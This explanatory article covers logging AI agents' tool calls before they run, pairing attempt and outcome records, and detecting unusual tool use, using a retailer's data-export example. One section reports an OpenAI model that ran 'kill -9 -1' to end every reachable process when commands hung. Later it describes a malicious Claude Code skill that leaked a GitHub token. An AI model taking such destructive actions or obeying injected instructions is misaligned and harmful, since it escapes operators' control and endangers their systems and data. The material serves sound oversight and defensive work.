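# Logging AI agents' tool calls when they are attempted, and detecting unusual tool use in real time

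## How an AI agent's tool call proceeds and what an audit log records

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file, running a shell command, or issuing a refund. A language model can only produce text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to run a named tool with given arguments. An audit log records these calls so that people outside the task, such as a security team or a regulator, can establish which agent did what, when, and on whose authority.

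Such logs matter more as agents increasingly take actions as well as read information. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They also cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

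### From request to result

*How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between the model and the application. The model requests an operation, the application's code runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model reads it and continues. This loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

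The software around the model that passes its tool calls to the tools and returns the results is the harness. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, counts as part of it nearly everything between the person and the model provider, including the permission rules and the stored transcript. A call that goes through normally passes six stages:

1. The model proposes a call. Its reply contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier for the call.
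2. The harness parses the reply and finds the tool that the call names.
3. A policy allows the call, refuses it, or holds it for a person to decide.
4. The harness dispatches the call, either straight to the tool or through a gateway, a service between the harness and the tools through which calls must pass.
5. The tool acts and an effect occurs: a database row changes, money moves, data leaves the company.
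6. A result returns to the harness, which adds it to the conversation for the model's next step.

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) say in *AEGIS* that, at the third stage, most current agent software forwards the model's call with little or no checking. Their firewall for tool calls answers each request with "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call suspends the agent for up to five minutes while a reviewer decides.

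Several pieces of software handle the later stages of a call. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an example in which someone wants a database status changed from "pending" to "paid". The agent turns the task into a call, a connector turns the call into a database command, and the database executes it. The response may then trigger further work or a retry. Each component can report that its own step succeeded even if nobody has checked what actually changed.

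One reply from the model can contain several calls, which run in parallel and can finish in any order. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each request has a unique identifier for matching it to its result. Joshi points out that if a harness instead matches results to calls in the order the calls started, it will close the wrong log entry when the second call finishes first.

Some tools also run outside the application. Anthropic's servers execute web search and a few other tools, and the call has usually finished by the time the application receives any sign of it. The application's harness cannot record such a call before it runs.

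### An export that does harm before it finishes

An invented example shows why the timing matters. An online retailer runs a customer-service agent that makes 20,000 tool calls a day across 1,000 sessions, or roughly one call every four seconds. Nearly all of them are order look-ups, address changes and small refunds. In one session, the agent requests an export of the customer table, perhaps because a customer's message contained a hidden instruction or because the model made a mistake. Data starts to leave the company 5 seconds after the request. The call finishes after 90 seconds, and the harness receives a result that reports success.

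For 85 seconds, then, the effect is under way but there is no result. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) distinguish events in the outside world from the evidence of them that reaches the software running the agent. They note that such effects generally cannot be rolled back. The retailer can delete a file on its own server, but no later tool call can retrieve a copy that a stranger has already downloaded.

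Checking the external system directly does not always show whether a tool call took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) includes "delayed visibility" among its failure modes, in which the action has succeeded but a follow-up read returns the old state because the change has not yet spread through the system.

Most tool calls finish so quickly that the gap between attempt and completion matters little. It matters more for slow calls such as bulk exports, mass deletions and long-running shell commands, which are the calls an operator has most reason to want a warning about.

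### How a call can end

Joshi sorts the ways a tool call can end into 13 classes, and the code of Joshi's harness distinguishes 21 outcomes, but seven are enough to understand a log.

| Ending | What the harness observes | What has happened in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | A result that reports success | Usually the whole effect, sometimes part of it |
| Failed | An error | Nothing, or part of the effect |
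| Refused | A denial by the policy or a person | Nothing |
| Timed out | No result within the time limit | Anything from nothing to the whole effect, which may still be under way |
| Cancelled | A request to stop, from a person or the harness | The same range |
| Crashed | The tool or its host stops working, or the harness finds an unfinished call when it restarts | The same range |
| Outcome unknown | No reliable evidence either way | One definite thing, which the harness cannot determine |

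Even the first two rows need careful interpretation. A service can apply only some of the requested changes and still return the usual success code, which *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* treats as a separate failure mode. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used interface between agents and tools, distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request was faulty, for example because it named a nonexistent tool, or that the server had a fault. An execution error occurs in the tool's own work, such as when a travel tool rejects a departure date in the past.

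A timeout shows even less about a call's effect, because it only records that the caller stopped waiting. In gRPC, a framework for calling functions on other machines, the client and server determine separately whether a call succeeded, and their results can differ. If the server finishes the work and sends its reply, but the reply arrives after the client's deadline, the call is a success on the server and an error on the client.

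Cancellation has the same weakness. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may ignore a request to cancel if it has already finished the work or cannot stop it, and the request can arrive too late because of network delay. The specification also advises clients to ignore any response that arrives after they have cancelled. Unless something logs that response first, this can discard the only message that would have shown how the call ended.

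Joshi saw both problems in practice. In one run, the harness reported that a command had "timed out after 3s", but the command still completed its side effect and held up the agent's turn for 45 seconds. In another test, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command after 4 seconds. The harness immediately reported that the command had aborted before completion, but the command finished its work in all three trials. These were small tests by a builder on a private application, so they don't show how common the fault is. They do show that a command logged as "timed out" or "cancelled" may still have taken effect.

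Timeouts, cancellations and crashes can leave the outcome of a tool call unknown. Trofimov and Novikov stress that "unknown" describes the software's evidence, since the effect either occurred or did not. The label still matters because an agent that guesses the outcome may take the wrong next step. Suppose an agent tries to pay an invoice and gets no acknowledgement. If it pays again, the supplier may receive the money twice. If it assumes success, the invoice may stay unpaid, and if it issues a refund, the original payment may never have gone through.

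*Metis* (2026) describes a system that returns a result under the call's original identifier whether the call succeeds, is refused, is cancelled before it runs or fails because of an internal error. A badly timed interruption can still leave a call with no result. Metis then adds a stub to mark the interruption, so that every identifier has an entry, but the stub doesn't reconstruct or reverse any effect the call had.

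### Audit log, trace and metric

A company that runs agents usually has plenty of records already, but these may not work as an audit log. Metrics are the least suitable. A metric is an aggregate number, such as calls per hour or average duration. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows that always collects token counts, session counts and tool-call durations, but keeps the arguments of tool calls, including shell commands, only for users who have opted in. At the retailer, the export would add one to a count of 20,000 and raise the day's average call duration by about 4.5 milliseconds, and nobody would notice either change.

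A debugging trace is much more detailed. It follows a single run step by step so that developers can find out why something broke or was slow. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), a trace typically records the model, the agent or pipeline that triggered the call, the retrieval steps before it, the delay and the cost. A trace of the export might well include the name of the table but could still lack the facts that matter in a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a tool history that shows that the agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the action.

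An audit log has to supply that evidence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires that every record follow the same schema, that every decision produce a record, that an auditor be able to detect later alterations, and that even an incomplete set of records help narrow down what the system did. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) also calls for records that software can add to but not rewrite, and that include the reason for each policy decision.

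There is some disagreement about whether one stream of data can serve both purposes. *AI Trust OS* proposes using organisations' existing operational telemetry for governance as well. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* rejects the common practice of treating audit as an ordinary log stream with a compliance tag. The events can probably come from the same place, but an audit log, unlike a trace, cannot have gaps. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where operators coped with volume by sampling, for example by logging one packet in every 1,000. At that rate the retailer would keep records of about 20 calls a day and would miss the export 999 times in 1,000.

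Srikumar and Nguyen advise against logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and they are right that the cost adds up. But most of the volume comes from prompts, reasoning and outputs, and a short entry for each of 20,000 tool calls makes a small file. Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit what is logged. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose credentials and private records to developers and auditors who do not need them.

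### Writing the record and reading it

The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients log tool usage for audit purposes, but it does not specify when. Logging a call when its result returns is convenient because the entry can then include the duration, status and output. A completion-only log adds an entry only after a tool call has finished. At the retailer, such a log contains nothing about the export until second 90, when all the data has gone. If the harness crashes at second 60, the entry may never appear. The log can also omit refused calls, because they never reach a tool and so never finish, even though a burst of refusals is a fairly good hint that something is wrong with an agent.

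The remedy is to log each call twice. The harness or the gateway writes an attempt record after the agent requests a call and before the tool runs. An outcome record with the same call identifier follows, showing how the call ended. Until the outcome record is written, the attempt record is an unmatched attempt, as the export's would be for most of its 90 seconds. The logger or the checker can also fail, so the operator has to decide in advance whether the call then proceeds (fail-open) or is refused (fail-closed).

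An early record is of little use if nobody looks at it for days. A check before execution holds the call until a program or a person allows or refuses it. Live detection scores records as they arrive, while the agent keeps working, and retrospective review examines them after the session or incident has ended. Any of these may compare a call with a baseline, which is a description of the agent's normal tool use, or consider the trajectory, which is the ordered series of the agent's steps in one task. The detection delay is the time from the attempt until a person or program can act on an alert. With a delay of 2 seconds, the retailer may still save all its data. With a delay of 40 seconds, it can save at most part of the table, and after 90 seconds it can only find out what it has lost.

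The retailer's operator therefore has to determine when the system writes the record of each tool call and when a person or a program reads it.

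## Writing a record before the tool runs

For the retailer's log to contain the export at second 0 instead of second 90, the harness has to write its first entry before it does anything else with the call. The procedure is short:

```
when the model requests a tool call:
    id = a new identifier for this call
    append to the log: ATTEMPT, id, time, session, tool, arguments
    wait until the log confirms that it has stored the entry

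    if the policy refuses the call:
        append to the log: OUTCOME, id, time, "refused"
        return the refusal to the model and stop

    run the tool, up to the time limit for that tool
    append to the log: OUTCOME, id, time, how the call ended
    return the result to the model
```

The harness writes the attempt record before the policy decision so that refused calls are logged too. It then waits for confirmation of the entry before dispatching the call, because software often collects log entries in memory and stores them a little later. If the harness dispatched the call in that interval and then crashed, the call might take effect without being logged. How safe a confirmed entry is depends on where it has been stored. Joshi's harness hands each entry to the operating system, which preserves it if the harness crashes but not if the machine loses power. Forcing every entry onto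 the disk also protects against power loss, but it is slower. If no confirmation comes, the operator's fail-open or fail-closed setting determines whether the call goes ahead.

The harness should create its own identifier for each call. The model's reply already contains one, but Joshi notes that weaker models sometimes send blank or duplicate identifiers. When a reply breaks off and the harness asks for it again, the second reply can also reuse the first reply's identifiers, so that one identifier has two results. The harness can store the model's identifier in a separate field.

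Some recent systems already log actions before carrying them out. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that stores its records before anything those records authorise leaves the process. In *LogAct*, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) present a design from Meta in which an agent must append each intended action to a durable log before a separate component executes it. They also added the scheme to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without access to its source code, by using the hooks it runs before each tool call. An operator can therefore get attempt records without rewriting a harness, as long as the harness provides a way to run code before the tool starts.

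### Where the likeness to databases ends

Databases have long used the same principle, called write-ahead logging. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, changes its data files only after it has flushed log records of those changes to permanent storage, according to its manual chapter *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*.

Suppose a bank's database moves $100 from one account to another and the power fails halfway. The log already contains both new balances, so the database can write them again when it restarts. This is safe even if one of them had reached the disk before the failure, because setting a balance to $400 twice still leaves $400. If the transfer did not yet count as complete when the power failed, the database restores the old balances instead.

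A database can recover because it controls both the log and the data, and because each log entry describes a change that software can repeat or reverse. An agent's attempt record usually lacks both properties. Repeating an entry such as "refund $40" may pay the customer another $40, and reversing it means asking the customer for the money back. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute this difficulty to agents' open-ended actions, which can be any code the model writes, with no fixed format and no defined way to undo or redo them.

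Even when the attempt is logged first, a crash can leave it unclear whether the tool ran. *L3M* points out that an effect on the world and the record of its result are still two separate operations. If the harness crashes between them, the log contains an attempt and no outcome, just as it would if the harness had crashed right before the tool started.

Some tool calls do behave like database changes. A tool that changes an address in the retailer's own database can save the call identifier in the same transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. But payments, emails and exports don't work like this. For them, the operator can only use the log to find which calls to investigate after a crash.

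LogAct's recovery reflects this limit. When the component that executes actions restarts, it adds a special entry to the log instead of repeating the interrupted action. The model then inspects the log and the outside systems and proposes repairs, which must pass the same checks as any other action. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not guarantee that this restores a clean state.

### When established systems write their entries

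Widely used logging systems differ in when they write, and an operator who reuses one for agents gets its timing along with it.

Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, can log the requests that people and programs make to its central server. Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines four stages at which a request can produce an entry:

- RequestReceived, as soon as the audit software receives the request and before it passes the request on.
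- ResponseStarted, after the headers of the response have gone out but before the body. Only long-running requests have this stage.
- ResponseComplete, when the server has sent the whole response.
- Panic, when the server hits a fatal error while handling the request.

The RequestReceived entry is in effect an attempt record, but the main example policy in the documentation turns that stage off for all requests. An operator who copies the policy therefore logs requests only when they complete, except for long-running ones.

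An entry written before the tool runs can still reach the security team late if entries are sent in batches. When Kubernetes sends its audit entries to another service, it by default collects them into batches of up to 400 and waits up to 30 seconds before sending a batch that is not full. At the retailer's rate of about one call every four seconds, with two entries per call, a batch would take more than 14 minutes to fill, so nearly every batch would be sent at the 30-second limit. With those settings, the attempt record for the export could reach the security team 25 seconds after the data began to leave.

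Linux can log system calls, which are requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the tool that configures this log, the kernel collects the details when a system call begins and writes the record when it ends. An older manual page on Debian's site describes a list of rules that the kernel checked when a call began. It says that this list would soon be removed and that some information, such as the exit value, is not available at that point. Arch Linux's current *AUDIT.RULES(7)* no longer includes the list.

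This matters less than it might seem for agents that run shell commands, because a command makes many system calls and most of them last a tiny fraction of a second. The system call that starts a program ends once the program has loaded, so Linux can record the start of a 90-second command almost immediately. But a system call that hangs, such as a read from a network drive that has stopped responding, leaves no record.

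The timing is more of a problem with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for collecting traces. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a tool call. The software that handles spans receives a signal when a span starts and when it ends, as OpenTelemetry's *Class* reference for its Ruby version explains, but a flush exports only spans that have ended. The simple processor in the Rust version likewise exports each span as soon as it ends, according to Mintlify's *span processors*. A dashboard that relies on these exports therefore shows a tool call only after it ends, just as a completion-only log does.

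A developer can use the start signal to send an early notice, which may be enough for live detection. But code that responds to the signal shouldn't wait for a log to confirm a record. According to OpenTelemetry, in the Python version this code runs on the same thread as the operation and should not block. A team that already uses OpenTelemetry would do better to keep it for debugging and write the attempt record separately.

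### Agent software that logs before and after

*Audit*, a page in the documentation for Microsoft's Entrabot agent, describes a wrapper around every call the agent makes to its file service. The wrapper writes an entry with the outcome "pending" before the call runs and a second entry with "success" or "failure" afterwards. Entrabot also gives the model a logging tool and tells it to use that tool before taking any action on a user's behalf. The wrapper is the better safeguard because it works whether or not the model follows instructions.

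Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* covers a server through which agents use the company's security products. If the operator turns logging on, each call produces two log lines. The first has the tool's name and arguments, and the second has the duration and either a short summary of the result or an error.

Both write an entry before the tool runs, but they make it hard to match that entry to the one recording the result. Microsoft's format gives each entry its own identifier and has no standard field for an identifier shared by both entries of a call, although a developer could add one to the free-form metadata. Zscaler's lines have no call identifier. If an agent makes two overlapping calls to the same tool and one fails, the log shows that one call succeeded and one failed, but there is no reliable way to tell which.

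PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, writes its audit log from a hook that runs after the tool. It forces each line onto the disk so that the line survives a crash, but the line doesn't exist until the tool has finished, so a crash during a call leaves no record of that call in the log.

Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes an arrangement between these two. Solace's agent platform logs each tool execution once, after the tool returns, but it also logs the earlier decision on whether the user may use that tool. It records refusals as warnings and permissions at the "debug" level, which many companies discard in production. An operator who keeps the debug entries has a rough record of attempts that includes the tool's name and the user. The entries omit the arguments, so an export of ten rows would look the same as an export of the whole customer table.

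### Eight calls in two logs

To see how much the timing of log entries matters, suppose the retailer's agent runs eight sessions, each with its own harness process and one tool call. In this example, the completion-only log adds an entry when a tool returns a result or an error, including a time-out error. It omits refused and cancelled calls, though some products log them. Times are measured from each request.

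| Call and what happens | Completion-only log at 1 s | At 10 s | At 100 s | Two-record log at 1 s | At 10 s | At 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order: completes at 0.3 s | Success | Success | Success | Attempt, success | Attempt, success | Attempt, success |
| Refund $40: the payment service returns an error at 2 s | Nothing | Error | Error | Attempt | Attempt, error | Attempt, error |
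| Change 5,000 addresses: the policy refuses at 0.1 s | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Attempt, refused | Attempt, refused | Attempt, refused |
| Export the customer table: completes at 90 s | Nothing | Nothing | Success | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt, success |
| Recalculate loyalty points: reaches its time limit at 30 s | Nothing | Nothing | Timed out | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt, timed out |
| Email 10,000 customers: an employee cancels at 6 s | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Attempt | Attempt, cancelled | Attempt, cancelled |
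| Delete old order files: the harness crashes at 4 s and restarts at 40 s | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt, crashed |
| Pay a supplier: the payment service never answers, and the tool has no time limit | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |

After 10 seconds, the completion-only log contains two of the eight calls, a look-up and a failed refund. The two-record log contains all eight, four of them as unmatched attempts. Those four entries don't show which calls have a problem. The export and the recalculation are still running, but the deletion has lost its harness and the payment has stopped responding.

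After 100 seconds, the completion-only log is still missing four calls, including the mass email and the attempt to change 5,000 addresses. An investigator would probably ask about those first. The two-record log leaves only one call unexplained, the payment to the supplier.

### A command that timed out

An attempted tool call can matter even when it has no effect. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model built to work unattended for long periods. In one session, many file searches had got stuck and every shell command hung. The model then ran `kill -9 -1`, which tells the operating system to immediately end every process the user is allowed to kill, without giving any of them a chance to save work. This would have ended every process the model could reach on its pod, a group of containers that run together on one machine, but the command timed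 out and did not execute.

OpenAI lists this among the low-severity actions that its new safeguards missed when it replayed earlier tasks. That rating makes sense if severity depends on the outcome, because the attempt had no effect. But the model tried to get past a technical obstacle by ending everything it could, and only a malfunctioning shell prevented that. The shell may work in the next session, so an operator would want to know about the attempt now.

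A completion-only log handles such a command badly. If the harness has no time limit, the log never gets an entry for the command. If it has one, the log gets a "timed out" entry alongside those for other commands that hung. If the command had worked and the harness ran on the same pod under the same account, the command might have stopped the harness too, leaving nothing to write the entry. An attempt record would exist in all three cases because the harness stores it before passing on the command.

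The stuck commands that came first were also informative, because a two-record log would show them as a growing number of unmatched attempts from one session. That is a sign of trouble whatever the agent does next. A single attempt doesn't establish a motive, though, and it is sensible to want to clear stuck processes.

### Resolving unmatched attempts

Every call is an unmatched attempt until it finishes, so the operator needs to know how many to expect at once. If the retailer's 20,000 daily calls last half a second on average, they add up to 10,000 seconds of tool use in a day of 86,400 seconds. That means about 0.12 calls are in progress at any moment, on average. A live list of unmatched attempts would nearly always be empty or have one entry, and the export would stay on it for a minute and a half. A busier operator would have a longer list and would need to sort it by tool and age.

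Each tool should have a deadline after which an unmatched attempt needs an explanation, for example 5 seconds for an order look-up, 30 seconds for a refund and two minutes for an export. A small program can then work through the overdue ones:

```
every few seconds, for each unmatched attempt past its tool's deadline:
    ask the target system whether it carried out the call with this id
    if it did:
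        append to the log: OUTCOME, id, "completed, found by query"
    if it did not, and can no longer do so:
        append to the log: OUTCOME, id, "no effect, found by query"
    otherwise:
        append to the log: OUTCOME, id, "unknown"
        alert a person if the tool can do serious harm
```

These deadlines find lost calls, but they would not catch the retailer's export, which ends normally after 90 seconds, within its two-minute deadline.

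An experiment in Xu's *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) suggests that querying the target system after a crash is worth the trouble. Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 invented cases, such as updating a support ticket, and replayed them while injecting ten kinds of fault, including crashes and lost replies. A separate record at the target showed what had happened. The full version of Xu's software logged each action before sending it, gave it a stable identifier that the target could recognise, and queried the target after a crash. It produced no repeated effects in 200 trials with crashes or duplicate requests, while each of three simpler versions produced them in 117 of those trials.

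One version kept the log and the identifiers but skipped the query. It also caused no duplicates, but in all 100 trials in which the software crashed after the effect and before recording it, this version could not tell whether the effect had occurred. With the query, that number fell to zero. An operator who has prevented duplicates may therefore still be unable to tell from the log whether some effects occurred.

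Xu's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Xu's own team built the target system to answer such queries. Many real services cannot look up a request by an identifier that the caller supplied. Even when a service can, a single "not found" reply soon after the attempt proves little, because the call's effect may not be visible yet. The pseudocode therefore requires both that the call has had no effect and that the target can no longer carry it out, for instance because the request has expired. Until then, "unknown" is the accurate entry. If better evidence turns up later, the program can append another outcome record with the same identifier and leave the earlier one in place.

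A call that never started should be labelled differently from one that may have run. Joshi labels calls that never started "not run" and calls that may have run "outcome unknown, check before repeating", but admits that after a crash the harness still marks calls that never started as unknown. A third log entry solves this for risky tools. The harness writes "dispatched", waits for confirmation, and then sends the call. If an attempt has no "dispatched" entry, the call certainly never reached the tool, so only calls with that entry may have run.

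Retries need a second identifier. If an agent requests a refund, gets no reply and tries again, it has made two calls for one intended refund. Each call should get its own attempt record, and both records should include the same operation identifier, which the harness also sends to the payment service. A service that supports such identifiers responds to the second request with the first result instead of paying again. An analyst should group records by operation to count refunds, but by call to find an agent stuck in a loop.

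If the target doesn't support identifiers, a condition in the request can prevent some repeated operations. One of Xu's operations moved a case to a new state only if the case was still in the expected old state. Even the simplest version of the software never repeated that operation, because the target rejected the second request. A request to "change the status from pending to paid" is safer to retry than one to "set the status to paid and send the money".

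The log can also end up with two copies of the same attempt record, because the harness has to send the record again if the confirmation gets lost. Anyone who analyses the log should treat entries with the same identifier, type and timestamp as one. Otherwise a brief network fault will look like a burst of activity by the agent.

### Objections to logging attempts

An attempt record shows that the agent requested a particular call, with particular arguments, at a particular time. For detecting misuse, this is often more useful than knowing what the call changed. But the record doesn't prove that the call had any effect. For example, the payment service may have rejected a refund that the agent requested. Log entries should therefore use wording such as "requested", and any report on what changed should rely on outcome records and the target systems' own data.

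Recording each call both before and after the tool runs roughly doubles the number of entries. In an example from Kubernetes' advice on capacity, 100 requests a second, logged at two stages, produce about 200 entries a second. The size of the log grows by less, because the arguments make up much of an entry and the outcome record needn't repeat them. In a 30-second task that Balakrishnan and colleagues measured, the log came to about 80 kilobytes, of which 70 were the agent's standing instructions. At the retailer, 40,000 one-kilobyte entries a day would take up 40 megabytes.

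Delay is the more serious drawback, since each call has to wait for the log. Xu's full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. On the slower of two test machines, which wrote to an external USB drive, the typical delay rose by about 91 milliseconds, and the delay that only one action in 20 exceeded rose by 1.3 seconds. Xu's software did far more than write two entries, so these figures are probably high for the procedure described here. Even so, it handled three actions a second on that machine, about 13 times the retailer's average rate.

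The delay may matter more for an agent that reads thousands of files an hour. Joshi's rule is to log a call in advance only if it has side effects, which avoids most of the delay. But the rule depends on what counts as a side effect. The export only reads the customer table, so a careless classification would exempt the call that the retailer most needed to see. It is safer to exempt tools by name, after checking how much data each can return and where it can send that data. Kubernetes allows this kind of selection, because its policy can turn off the early stage for only some requests.

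Logging a tool call before it runs does not stop the call. It only gives a person or another program time to step in. According to Polyclaw's *Tool Activity*, the product logs tool calls with statuses that include "started" and "denied" and gives each call a risk score, but the scoring does not block calls by itself.

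## Choosing what each record contains and where it is made

An attempt record can arrive on time but contain too little to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes a log's coverage, which is how many of the relevant actions appear in it, from its fidelity, which is whether each entry has enough fields for someone to reconstruct the action. An entry that says an agent queried a database but omits the query adds to coverage but adds little to fidelity. At the retailer, an entry containing only "export requested" would give no one a reason to act quickly, even if it arrived immediately.

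### Fields of the attempt and outcome records

The attempt record should hold everything that is available when the request arrives. The outcome record adds the rest.

| Field | Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Both | Which outcome belongs to which attempt? |
| Operation identifier | Attempt | Is this a new action or a retry? |
| Session identifier | Both | Which other calls belong to the same task? |
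| Parent call identifier | Attempt | Which earlier call, perhaps by another agent, led to this one? |
| Sequence number | Both | In what order did the session's entries arise, and is one missing? |
| Agent and its version | Attempt | Which agent made the request? |
| Human identity | Attempt | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Model and its version | Attempt | Which model chose the call? |
| Tool and its version | Attempt | What code was about to run? |
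| Arguments | Attempt | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Time | Both | When did the request arrive, and when did the call end? |
| Policy decision, rule and reason | Outcome | Why did the call go ahead, or why not? |
| Approver | Outcome | Did a person approve the call? |
| Result or error | Outcome | How did the call end, and how much did it affect? |

For the retailer's export, the pair might look like this:

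```
{ "type": "ATTEMPT",
  "call_id": "c-8841",  "operation_id": "op-5120",
  "session_id": "s-0417",  "parent_call_id": null,  "seq": 7,
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:10Z",
  "agent": "customer-service, release 31",
  "on_behalf_of": "customer 5d0e91...",
  "model": "model-x, version 4",
  "tool": "export_table, version 2.3",
  "arguments": { "table": "customers", "columns": "all",
                 "row_limit": null,
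                 "destination": "outside storage account 7731" } }

{ "type": "OUTCOME",
  "call_id": "c-8841",  "session_id": "s-0417",  "seq": 8,
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:03:40Z",
  "policy": { "decision": "allowed", "version": 12,
              "rule": "service-agents-may-export",
              "reason": "tool is on the agent's list" },
  "approved_by": null,
  "result": "success",  "rows": 250000,  "bytes_sent": 85000000 }
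```

The missing row limit and the outside destination in the attempt record are alarming at second 0. The outcome record shows why nothing stopped the export. The policy checked only that the agent had permission to use the tool, and no person approved the call.

The outcome record contains the policy decision because the harness writes the attempt record before the policy runs. But while the export is running, the log doesn't show which rule allowed it. For risky tools, the operator should put the decision in the "dispatched" entry. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) uses a separate log for decisions. Its entries contain the policy's reasons and share two identifiers with the log of calls, so an analyst can join the two logs.

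A tool call's arguments are easy to leave out of a record. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), the seven minimum audit fields in a specification called AIMS include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, asks developers to log those arguments. Auditors need them to check whether an agent obeyed its rules. The paper proposes a test in which the claim that an agent follows a policy is "undecidable" if a required field is absent. For example, a log without destinations can't show whether an agent obeyed a rule against exports to outside accounts.

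The person responsible for a call is often the hardest field to fill in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. It describes an "attribution gap", in which a call has a valid credential but nobody can connect it to a task that a person authorised. If a person approves the call, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also stores the approver's identity, the time and the prompt that the approver saw. The prompt matters because an employee who approved "export a report" did not knowingly approve exporting every customer record.

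Version fields let an investigator work out what `export_table` did at the time of the call. *Agent Flight Recorder* stores hashes of the agent's and tools' code, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the code does, even if a developer forgets to raise the version number.

Some published formats need splitting before they can serve as attempt records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for requests between agents. It includes a useful parent identifier, but it also contains the outcome and duration, so the software can complete it only after the request ends. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) lists "what was attempted" among the questions an audit must answer, but its status field allows only success, denied and failed, none of which fits an export that is still running.

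The layout of an entry affects how easily analysts can search it. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company logged coding agents on more than 1,100 of its own machines, mainly through hooks in the code editor Cursor. The first version stored each event much as Cursor supplied it, so the text of a command was in different places for different events. This made searching awkward, so Elastic moved the tool, command, file path and server into fixed fields at the top of each entry and kept the raw copy for everything else. The fixed fields include a session identifier but no call identifier, so an analyst has to look in the raw copy for a way to match the events before and after a command.

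### Five places to record a call

The same call passes several points at which software could record it.

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses | Could the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness hook | Tool, arguments, session, model, and calls the harness refuses | Events without a hook, tools that run on the model provider's servers, and what a command does once it has started | Yes, if the agent's shell runs under the same account as the harness |
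| Gateway | Each call that passes through it, with arguments and policy decision | Calls that go around it, local commands, and calls the harness refuses | Not normally, if it runs on another machine with its own credentials |
| Tool server | The request as it arrived, the code that ran, and errors | Calls refused earlier, other tools, and often the human behind the request | Often yes for a server on the agent's machine, normally no for a remote one |
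| Operating-system kernel | Processes, file access and network connections, whether or not a tool call caused them | Session, purpose, the content of encrypted traffic, and work on other machines | Only with administrator rights |
| Target service's log | The reads and changes that the service carried out, and requests it rejected | Requests that never arrived, and often whether a person or an agent sent them | Not unless its credentials cover the log or its settings |

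A harness hook provides the most context, but it can fail without anyone noticing, as Elastic found. Cursor splits the path of a hook script at spaces, so a script in a folder with a space in its name never ran and produced no error. Cursor also reads its hook settings only when it starts. Because people hadn't restarted it, no entries arrived, even though Elastic's deployment tool showed success on every machine. Elastic's script approves each action before writing the entry, so that a logging fault can't delay a developer. An operator who wants a confirmed record of each attempt has to write the entry before approving the action.

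An agent's software can run commands that are not tool calls. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes an attack that used a malicious skill (a package of instructions for Claude Code), which researchers at their company, Datadog, reproduced in a controlled test. While the harness was still preparing the prompt, the skill ran a command that fetched a GitHub access token and sent it to a destination the attacker controlled. The model later refused to run the skill, but the token had already leaked. A hook that fires on the model's tool calls could have missed the command because the model had not requested it. A kernel log on that machine could have recorded the process and the network connection.

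A gateway is harder for the agent to alter, but it covers only the traffic that reaches it. Levine and colleagues found agents and other applications at Datadog that contacted model providers directly instead of using the company's gateway. A gateway for tools has the same weakness unless the tools reject connections from elsewhere. The retailer can arrange this by giving the database password to nothing on the agent's side except the gateway.

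The kernel log contains far more entries than the agent's own log. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports that Sysdig, which sells software that combines kernel and harness data, claims the kernel log records about seven processes for every action in the agent's log. The figure has no sample or method behind it, but it is plausible for coding agents because one command to run a test suite can start many programs. If it is roughly right, 100 logged actions come with about 700 processes, and the extra 600 don't suggest that the agent is hiding anything.

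The ratio probably wouldn't apply to the retailer, because its tools mostly send requests to databases and payment services, and one long-running server process can handle thousands of them. The kernel would produce a useful record of 85 megabytes going to an outside address, but its records would not show whether a request looked up an order or changed an address.

The target service's log is made closest to the tool call's effect. However, as Levine and colleagues point out, if an agent uses an engineer's token, the log may show that the token read customer data without showing whether the engineer or the agent was responsible. Giving each agent its own account removes this ambiguity.

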